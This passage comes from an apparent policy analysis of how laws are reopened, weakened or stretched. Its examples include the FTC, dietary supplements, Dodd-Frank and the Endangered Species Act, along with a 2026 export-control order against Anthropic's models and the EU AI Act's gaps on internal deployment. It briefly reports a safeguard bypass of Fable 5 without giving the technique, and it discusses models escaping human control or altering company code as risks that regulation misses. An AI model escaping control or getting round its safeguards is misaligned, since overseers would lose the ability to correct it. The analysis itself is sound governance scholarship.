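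The evidence of industry influence is stronger here than in the EU's AI omnibus, because the businesses under investigation organised the campaign and the cuts followed their complaints sector by sector. President Carter also had his own reasons for supporting part of the bill. In his signing statement (Carter (1980), in *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*), he criticised the veto but welcomed the requirements to carry out economic analysis and choose the least burdensome rule, which he said followed his own programme against excessive regulation. Democrats held both chambers in 1980, as they had when Congress expanded the FTC's powers five years earlier, so the law's supporters could not have predicted the cuts from party majorities.

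The dietary supplements law of 1994 began with a safety scare. In 1989 contaminated batches of L-tryptophan, an amino acid sold as a sleep aid, made more than 1,500 people ill and killed at least 37. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by scrutinizing supplements more closely. Manufacturers and health food shops then persuaded huge numbers of customers to write to Congress. A television advertisement that showed armed agents raiding Mel Gibson's home over a bottle of vitamin C helped their campaign.

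In 1994 Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act without a recorded vote. Before then, the FDA could treat a supplement ingredient as a food additive and require its maker to show that it was safe. The act took supplements out of that category, so companies can sell them without approval, and the FDA has to prove that a product poses a significant or unreasonable risk. In 2004 the stimulant herb ephedra became the first supplement the FDA banned under this test. In 2019 the agency estimated that the market had grown from about 4,000 products in 1994 to at least 50,000.

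Industry organised the campaign, but many ordinary people took part willingly because they wanted their vitamins. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the direction of the change is clear but its cause is mixed. For safety law, the important change was the shift in the burden of proof, which took only a few words. The chemicals law had already shown what happens when an agency with little data carries that burden.

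The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, applied stricter supervision, including regular stress tests, to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks said the rules suited giant banks but not them, and Barney Frank, who co-wrote the act, agreed that the threshold was too low. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and left the Federal Reserve discretion over banks above $100 billion. Sixteen Democratic senators and one independent voted for the change, giving it more than enough votes to end debate.

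Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that the 2018 law, and the way the Fed had carried it out, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Economists still disagree about whether the old rules would have saved the bank. Frank's support for raising the threshold is a reason to think the original one was partly a mistake, but he had joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015, and it failed the same weekend as Silicon Valley Bank.

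Frontier AI laws also depend on thresholds of this kind. An amendment raising the states' $500 million revenue threshold could exempt several developers without removing any duties from the text.

### A failed rewrite and a law its defenders keep shut

After Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, the House voted 240–185 in May 1995 to rewrite the Clean Water Act, weakening protection for wetlands and giving regulators more room to waive pollution limits. President Clinton threatened a veto. The bill died in the Senate because John Chafee, the Rhode Island Republican who chaired the responsible committee, never brought it forward. The following year the same House passed the pesticide law unanimously. One difference is that environmental groups had helped shape the pesticide law, while the water bill offered them almost nothing.

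The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is the clearest case of supporters refusing to reopen a law. It is unusually strict. An earlier version told agencies to protect species "where practicable", and the officials who drafted the 1973 act deliberately left those words out. Congress loosened the act slightly in 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, and last renewed it in 1988.

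The Endangered Species Act's authorization lapsed in 1992, but its duties stayed in force and Congress has funded them every year since. According to High Country News (1995), environmental groups chose to delay reauthorization because they feared the timber industry and its allies. They delayed again two years later, fearing an amendment that would make the government pay landowners for restrictions. After the 1994 elections, critics of the act replaced its supporters on the key committees.

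Declining to reopen the Endangered Species Act did not fully protect it. In the spring of 1995 Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas attached a moratorium on new listings of endangered species to a defence spending bill, and the moratorium won 60 votes in the Senate. In 2011 Congress used a budget bill to take wolves in Montana and Idaho off the protected list. Agencies can also change what the act means through regulation. Since the 1970s a regulation has defined "harm" to a protected animal to include destroying its habitat, and in 2025 the Trump administration proposed to delete that definition.

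In March 1995, Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act that would exempt landowners with fewer than five acres and give states more authority. According to High Country News, opponents appeared to treat this compromise as the starting point for deeper changes.

Defenders have disagreed about this strategy for years. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that some readily conceded that the act relies too much on penalties and offers landowners too few incentives, but feared that opponents would use its defects to gut it. That autumn the House passed an overhaul, but the Senate ignored it. Morning Consult (2017) found Democrats and environmentalists still divided over whether to negotiate.

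The latest attempt, the ESA Amendments Act, passed a House committee 25–16 in December 2025 (Doyle 2025, *House committee approves Republican ESA bill*). It would rank species by priority for listing and end automatic protection for those classed as threatened. In April 2026 the House adopted a rule that barred floor amendments (RCRC 2026, *House Cancels Floor Vote on ESA Amendments Act*). This was the take-it-or-leave-it offer of Romer and Rosenthal's model, and it failed because the decisive members preferred the existing law to the bill. Leaders cancelled the vote the same day after six Florida Republicans and others objected (Yachnin, Brugger and colleagues 2026, *House leaders pull Endangered Species Act bill*). Some of the Floridians were worried about offshore drilling (Brugger 2026, *Future unclear for House ESA overhaul*). The sponsor said he expected to revive the bill but gave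 no date.

Refusing to reopen the act has protected its text for more than thirty years, but has also left it without the incentives that some of its supporters think it needs.

### Measuring how long laws last

Individual cases can support almost any view, so political scientists have also counted how often laws and programmes end or change. Most of their studies estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a law in force at the start of a year will end or change during it. Small differences in this rate add up, so if 3% of the remaining programmes end each year, half are gone after about 23 years, compared with under 14 years at 5%.

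*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. Many were later ended, and the risk depended on how much the current Congress differed from the one that had created the programme. When the party that had passed a programme lost seats, the programme became more likely to be cut or ended. This directly supports the advice to compare the coalition that passed a law with the present one.

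David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, although the work of some continued elsewhere.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress tended to amend major laws sooner if they had passed under divided government or over strong opposition. A frontier AI law that passed narrowly would therefore probably be reopened earlier than one that passed with broad support, as the 2016 chemicals amendments did. The study does not distinguish amendments that added duties from those that removed them.

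*Congress in Reverse* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2020), a study of major repeals since 1877, finds that repeals are rare and most likely when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. The Republicans of 1995 fit this description well, but their version of the Clean Water Act was not enacted because the Senate and the president could still block it. The new Democratic majorities of 2027 come to power after a much shorter time in the minority.

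All these studies count visible events, so none of them would record the FDA's new burden of proof as a large loss, and the higher bank threshold would count as an ordinary amendment. The studies are a better guide to whether a law will survive than to how strong it will be.

### The laws missing from the record

Every list of reopened laws, including the one above, is also skewed toward successes, because supporters of a law tend to reopen it when they expect to win. Suppose twenty laws need repair. Politics favours the supporters of ten, who reopen them, and eight come out stronger. Supporters of the other ten keep them closed, because eight of those would have come out weaker. The success rate in the public record is then 80%, but it would have been 50% if Congress had reopened all twenty.

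Opponents also choose when to seek amendments, as the banks did in 2018, so a list of their successes makes reopening a law look more dangerous than it is. A study of enacted amendments misses the bills that failed, such as the attempts to weaken the Clean Air Act in 1982 and the Clean Water Act in 1995.

Expiry dates partly avoid this problem, since Congress sets them years ahead and neither side can choose the timing. Four of the laws here came up because an authorization was running out. Congress cut the FTC's powers, tried and failed to weaken the Clean Air Act, has never renewed the Endangered Species Act, and has so far postponed changes to the chemicals law. One of the four forced reopenings therefore led to a cut. The sample is small, but selection bias affects it less.

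In all four cases, money or the power to raise it expired, while the duties on companies continued. Supporters of the species law could therefore refuse a bad bill without losing much. EU lawmakers had a harder choice in 2026 because the high-risk duties were about to start. If the duties in a frontier AI law expired, its supporters would be in a worse position than either group, since refusing a weak renewal would leave them with no law.

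## Using existing powers on AI without changing the law

Reinterpreting an existing law appeals to officials who cannot pass a new one and do not want to reopen an old one. It needs no vote, and an agency can sometimes act within days. It also seems to avoid the danger that worries defenders of the Endangered Species Act, which is that hostile legislators could weaken a law once it is reopened.

The model of blocking senators helps explain the appeal of using existing powers. Suppose an old law has a strictness of 40 on AI, and an agency reinterprets it to reach 60. Congress cannot undo the change, because the senator at 65 refuses any cut. But if the agency goes to 80, Congress could set the law at 50. Reinterpretation therefore protects a statute from amendment only while enough legislators tolerate the new reading. Something similar happened to the Federal Trade Commission, which tried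 to restrict children's advertising under its general power over unfair practices and then lost several powers in 1980.

### The survey of 2024 and its leading candidate

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI ranked existing US powers by how useful they would probably be for overseeing frontier AI. The Defense Production Act came first, followed by export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. Reviews of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act and the laws on biological and chemical weapons ranked lower.

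Each of these powers has a limit that comes from its original purpose. Funding conditions bind only companies that take federal money. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over "unfair" practices, and its settlements with companies that protected data badly have often required outside audits. But it works case by case and has little experience with weapons. The main emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts "informational materials", and it has been unclear whether a model's weights would count. In February 2026 the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly on another subject, ruling that it does not allow the president to impose tariffs.

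The government was already using the Defense Production Act for this purpose. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make developers of the most capable models report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. The department relied on a section of the act that lets the president collect information for national defense, and it was requiring reports by January 2024. It had mostly used that section for one-off industry surveys and had last surveyed AI in 1994. Critics objected that the act was about increasing production, not restricting it. The institute thought that argument was weak but considered an open-ended reporting duty unusual.

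In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule, and the requirement lapsed. It had covered parts of three frontier safety duties: risk assessment, reporting and the security of weights. Congress never voted on it and no court ruled against it. Even a finished rule would have needed Congress to renew the act's powers, which were due to expire in September 2025.

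### The order to Anthropic

The institute had also predicted new uses of export controls "in the near future". On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

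Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

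A foreign person, in this context, is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered users abroad, foreign visitors and students in the United States, and some of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would withdraw both models from all users.

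Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that a certain transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comment. BIS sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022 about sales to China and Russia. Such letters usually concern particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

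Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

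Both provisions were an awkward fit. The first concerns a list of countries, while the order covered the whole world, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. The second is subject to the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote a letter to ask whether the department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for emergency orders in a statute written for AI.

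Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. An official can therefore create a licence requirement for hundreds of millions of users with less internal review than one company's licence application gets.

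### Is using a model remotely an export?

Under export law, a company can also export technology without sending it abroad. If it releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". This happens, for example, when an engineer from India receives secret chip designs in California. Anyone who copies a model's weights probably receives controlled technology in this sense, if the weights are controlled at all.

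Ordinary users never receive the weights, only answers from a model running on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". BIS had already told companies, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

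The government could answer that a user can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But export rules already allow a similar risk with ordinary software. Showing a foreign national the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

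The regulations might also apply to a model's answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. A model that explains how to build such a tool might therefore export that information to whoever asked. This theory would cover ordinary users, which a control on the weights alone would not. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers. To block all use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the letter did not try to do.

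Anthropic had a possible defence in the exemption for published software, but this defence is hard to reconcile with the argument that remote use is not an export. To claim the exemption, Anthropic would have to say it had made the model freely available to the public, whereas the argument that nothing crosses the border depends on Anthropic having kept the model to itself.

In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted the department already had this power. This is not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to clarify existing law. The order's legal basis was strong for the few employees who could handle the weights but weak for everybody else.

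### The reasons on each side

The government never published its evidence, so its reasons are known mainly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. He said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

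If the problem was a weak safeguard, Anthropic could solve it by repairing the safeguard. But if the government needed time to protect its systems, the order made sense even for a minor weakness, because no safeguard is perfect and the underlying model was very dangerous. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The need for time is the stronger reason, but the law Lutnick used is about who receives a technology, and a general delay would have had to apply to Americans too.

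Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company argued that if such a finding justified withdrawing a model, developers could hardly release any new ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same flaws, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

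Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but the government did not publish a rebuttal or restrict the other models that could do the same. Kessler told the House committee that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". If so, publishing even a summary of that evaluation would have answered much of the criticism.

Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power just before the order, with protection against political favouritism.

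That protection mattered because the company was already in a dispute with the administration. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before. In August a federal judge in California struck down the label. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her ruling that an empty invocation of national security "is not a blank check", and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". But a divided appeals court panel in Washington let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's models out of its supply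 chain, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked for another hearing.

None of this proves that the export order was a punishment. But without published criteria, Lutnick could not show that he would have treated another company the same way.

### How the order ended

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the general statute under which companies challenge agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

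The government began to ease the controls three days later. Lutnick wrote that a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

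The reversal came with conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the disputed technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests.

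Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers. As a result, no court has decided whether using a model remotely is an export. The department can make the same claim again, and the next developer to receive a letter will have only hours to decide whether to obey an order that may be unlawful.

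### Tobacco, laboratory tests and greenhouse gases

Officials stretched many old laws before export law. Three American examples led to court rulings, each with a different outcome.

In 1996 the FDA classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, so that it could restrict cigarette advertising and stop sales to children. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against it, 5 to 4. The majority reasoned that the statute requires the FDA to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, so the agency's own findings about smoking would have obliged it to ban cigarettes. Yet Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA wanted only to restrict cigarettes, but an agency that applies an old law to another product also takes on the duties that law imposes.

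Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009. The statute requires the agency's approval for many new products but forbids it to ban cigarettes outright. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported the bill, while rivals complained that its advertising limits would protect Philip Morris's lead. The statute also let the FDA extend its rules to other tobacco products, and in 2016 the agency did so for e-cigarettes. Congress had taken nine years after the FDA's defeat in court to pass a law written for tobacco, but that law let the agency cover a new product without another vote.

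The FDA lost again over laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, often to diagnose disease. The agency had long considered these tests medical devices but had mostly not regulated them. In 2024 it issued a rule to phase in its usual requirements. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that such a test is a professional service and that the statute covers physical products. The FDA did not appeal, and it withdrew the rule that September. Congress had considered a bill to give the agency clear authority over the tests but never passed it.

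This case is the closest to the Anthropic order. Hosting a model is also something a company does for its customers on its own equipment, and BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service. Here too, a bill that would have settled the matter was still pending in Congress.

Supporters of reinterpreting existing laws like the example of greenhouse gases best, because the reinterpretation succeeded. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled, again by 5 votes to 4, that carbon dioxide fits the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. The EPA concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and it limited emissions from new cars and trucks. This reading of the law, which Congress had not clearly foreseen, supported national rules for well over a decade.

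The EPA had less success using the Clean Air Act on power plants. In 2015 it told states to cut emissions, partly by moving generation from coal to gas and renewable energy. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect, and in 2022 it ruled that the EPA lacked the power to require such a shift. The majority relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. In February 2026, the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle limits that depended on it, arguing that the act had never given it this power. Health and environmental groups sued to restore both.

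One administration based the EPA's greenhouse gas rules on its interpretation of an existing statute, and a later administration removed them by interpreting the same statute differently. Congress never repealed the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases. If a statute had explicitly set limits on these gases, removing the limits would have required a vote in Congress.

### Courts no longer defer to agencies

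Under a 1984 ruling called *Chevron*, when a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended this on 28 June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

The end of Chevron deference affects AI directly because old statutes rarely answer questions about it. Words such as "technology", "release" and "device" were clear enough for the things legislators had in mind, but become ambiguous when an agency applies them to a hosted model. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024), published before the Loper ruling, described Justice Elena Kagan's worry at the hearing that the government would lose some of its ability to respond to AI. The majority was not persuaded that technical subjects need an exception. According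 to JD Supra's *The Loper Decision & Future of AI Regulation*, the Court held that a technical ambiguity does not imply that Congress meant the agency to resolve it.

Agencies still have some discretion. The 2024 ruling that ended *Chevron* deference left in place earlier decisions that had relied on it, and courts still give weight to an agency's findings of fact. Congress can also expressly delegate a decision, for example by letting an agency update a compute threshold. This favours new or amended statutes over reinterpreting existing ones, because drafters can include such a power.

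The loss of judicial deference also constrains agencies that want to weaken a law. *Chevron* initially helped the Reagan administration deregulate, according to Stanford Law School's *Lessons from the End of Chevron*. The EPA now has to persuade judges of its new reading of the Clean Air Act on the merits, just as it would with a stricter one.

### Is existing law enough?

Some people think new AI statutes are mostly unnecessary. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that generally favours markets over regulation, argues that governments should apply existing law to harms that actually occur. Fraud is illegal even when the criminal uses a chatbot, and people can sue a company that sells a harmful product whether or not the product contains AI. On this view, special rules for AI would burden useful products to prevent harms that ordinary law already punishes.

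Existing powers largely work for everyday harms. They work less well for catastrophes, because ordinary law mostly acts after someone has been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. If a developer with $50 billion in assets takes a risk that could cause $500 billion in damage, liability makes it weigh at most a tenth of the harm. Victims would also have to learn what the company knew beforehand, and there may be no record of that if companies have no duty to assess risks and report incidents.

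Governing for Impact, a group that develops regulatory proposals, would use existing law to create new rules, not to avoid them as ICLE would. In 2024 the group wrote a report with the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, on what agencies could do about AI without waiting for Congress. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* lists federal grants and contracts, the Defense Production Act and emergency powers among the tools available.

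The report was a useful catalogue of existing powers, but its approach depends on an administration that wants to use them. The reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, one of the report's models, ended within seven months of its publication. Supporters of this approach can fairly reply that an unused power does no harm, and that a year of reports was better than none while Congress did nothing.

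The June order is a harder test for both. The administration that issued it had promised to spare AI developers from regulation and, ten days earlier, had ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models in an executive order. When it concluded that a model was too dangerous, it had no suitable power to stop the release, so it used export law. Free-market critics were among the harshest. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that the order amounted to the licensing regime the president had just ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary scheme he had set up instead.

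### Speed, reach, certainty and durability

The advantage of using existing powers is speed, but only some of them are fast. Lutnick's letter took effect three days after the models came out, whereas an agency that has to write a rule needs months or years. BIS took about a year to get from Biden's order to a proposed rule, and then ran out of time. A few days can be decisive when the government needs to stop a dangerous model, but the time saved by skipping Congress matters much less for a lasting duty such as an annual audit.

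Existing powers apply only under conditions that were chosen for other purposes. Lutnick's order concerned foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that checked passports could have obeyed the same order and kept serving every American, including criminals. R Street pointed out that an American could also have passed the model's answers to a foreigner. Export law would also give the government little basis to act if a company used a dangerous model only internally, with staff who were all citizens or permanent residents.

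Besides a pause, the order led to promises from Anthropic. Its promise to report malicious activity resembles a duty to report incidents, and its promise of early testing by the government resembles part of a risk assessment. But Anthropic made these promises in private talks. They do not bind OpenAI or Google, and the public cannot easily check whether Anthropic keeps them.

Relying on existing powers leaves both developers and the government unsure of the law. Companies had relied for years on BIS's published view that remote access was not an export, and one letter set that view aside. The government cannot be sure of its power either, since a developer might win in court when the government most needed the order. Congress could remove this uncertainty by amending export law or by writing a new power to stop a model.

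Biden's reporting requirement lasted about a year, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The vehicle limits on greenhouse gases, which a Supreme Court ruling supported, lasted much longer, but a later administration still ended them. The threat of using a stretched power can outlast any single use of it, though. When asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process.

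## Adding AI duties to laws built for other things

Even if Congress amended export law to cover hosted models, that law would still be about foreigners. In the same way, a duty added to any old law takes on the law's trigger, along with three other features, unless the drafters change them:

- Regulated party: the person or company that must comply.
- Enforcer: the agency or court that deals with breaches.
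- Idea of harm: the kind of damage lawmakers had in mind.

If the EU added a sentence to its general product safety law requiring companies to report whenever an AI model escapes human control, an escape during training would not be covered, because the law applies when a company sells a consumer product. The duty would fall on the product's manufacturer, which could be a small firm that sells a homework app and rents the model behind it from a frontier developer. National authorities would enforce the rule, and their inspectors mostly check goods such as toys and phone chargers. Because the law is concerned with injury to consumers, an inspector who learned of an escape that hurt nobody might have no grounds to act. Drafters could override each of these features, but they would then effectively be writing a new law within the existing one.

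### Seven duties and four old frameworks

The first table compares the seven frontier safety duties with what four older frameworks already require: EU product safety rules, US export controls, EU and US medical device law, and the EU's revised product liability directive.

| Duty | Product safety | Export control | Medical devices | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Partial: makers document how they control risks | None | Quality system for the device | None |
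| Risk assessment | Before sale, for expected uses | By officials, about who receives the item | Before sale, often with clinical evidence | None |
| Incident reporting | Accidents with goods on sale | None | Deaths and serious injuries | None |
| Outside audit | For some riskier goods | None | For riskier devices | None |
| Security of model weights | Security of the goods sold | Against release to foreigners | Security of the device | Only if poor security makes a product defective |
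| Whistleblower protection | Left to other laws | Left to other laws | Left to other laws | Left to other laws |
| Obeying an order to stop | Withdrawal or recall | Stops exports, not use at home | Withdrawal or recall | None: courts award money |

Medical device law comes closest to a full set of duties, but its coverage depends on the maker offering the product for a medical use. It mostly doesn't cover a developer that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims for it, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. Product liability law imposes almost no duties before harm occurs.

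The frameworks do worse on the dangers particular to frontier AI, which the second table covers.

| Danger | Product safety | Export control | Medical devices | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers during training | Missed | Reached only if a foreigner gets controlled technology | Missed, apart from trials on patients | Missed unless the product reaches the market |
| Use inside the developer | Mostly missed | Foreign staff only | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |
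| General-purpose capability | Hard to test without a stated use | Reached if officials control the model | Only the medical uses the maker claims | Reached after damage |
| Loss of control | Only as a fault in goods on sale | Missed | Only as a fault in the device | Only damage to individuals, after sale |

Export control, through its rule on deemed exports, is the only one of the four that can apply to a model before anyone sells it. Even then, officials consider who has the model rather than what it might do on its own.

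### The AI Act's product-safety design

The EU wrote a new law for AI but took many of its parts from product safety law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the AI Act "is not a standalone instrument" but a module of the EU's product-safety system. That goes a little far, since the act has its own scope and duties. But the EU's general market surveillance regulation does apply to AI systems as if they were products.

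The act uses two product-safety concepts throughout. The "intended purpose" of a system is the use that its maker states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Placing on the market" means supplying something on the EU market for the first time in the course of business. Both concepts suit a lift, because its maker knows what it is for, inspectors can test it for that use before anyone rides in it, and it endangers nobody while it is still a design.

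A frontier model has no single purpose, and it can be dangerous before anyone sells it. The European Commission's original April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. For the most capable models, the chapter bases duties on capability instead of purpose. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk, whatever its stated purpose. Developers of such models must address risks that include loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. This solved the problem that frontier models have no single purpose, but the duties still attach to models that a developer places on the market.

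The new chapter also left a gap for narrower models, which can be dangerous because they are very good at one thing. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines the biological risk that ESM3, a model that generates proteins, might pose. It concludes that ESM3 seems to fall into this gap, partly because the act's wording is ambiguous and partly because the Commission interprets "general-purpose" narrowly in its guidelines.

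*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces several gaps in frontier AI rules to assumptions carried over from product regulation. Regulators of ordinary products can assume that a company finishes developing a product before using it, that the danger comes from outside users, and that duties can wait until the product reaches the market. These assumptions fail when a developer uses one model to build the next.

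### Does the AI Act cover use inside the developer?

Developers often use their best models themselves before selling them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. Internal versions can also be riskier. Kwon and Casper point out that some will comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or start training runs.

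The AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers this kind of use. Pistillo's main argument that it does has four steps:

1. The act applies to a company that puts an AI system "into service", and this includes supplying the system for the company's own use in the EU.
2. For general-purpose models, as opposed to systems, the only trigger is placing them on the market.
3. Recital 97, part of the act's introductory text, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
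4. To be useful inside a company, a model nearly always has to be part of a system with tools and permissions.

Most frontier models would therefore come under the act once their developers started using them for real work in the EU. The Commission's guidelines also give using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

A developer has two good replies to this. First, the same recital exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exemption for a research assistant, though the answer would be that an assistant that helps write the next commercial model is essential to a product. Second, recitals can help to interpret an article but cannot override one, and the article on scope mentions only placing models on the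 market.

Whether the act covers an internal model can also depend on where the developer's staff use it, even though the danger of the model escaping is the same. If every engineer who uses the model works in California, the developer may not have put anything into service in the EU. If the Dublin office uses it too, the act probably applies. The act may also apply if staff in Dublin only use the model's output.

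Even if this argument succeeded, regulators would not learn much about internal models. Under the Code of Practice, developers send the AI Office detailed reports on a model only when they place it on the market. For models that stay inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a general description of the company's safety process, plus reports of serious incidents.

Internal models also keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to require a new assessment. A lift maker could not easily keep changing its product this way, because customers expect next month's lift to match the one the inspectors approved.

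### The research exemption and the Commission's inquiries

The first of the act's two research exemptions covers systems and models built and used only for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law. That law treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it puts the development of products and production processes in a separate category. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, but not a system that speeds up work on a company's next product.

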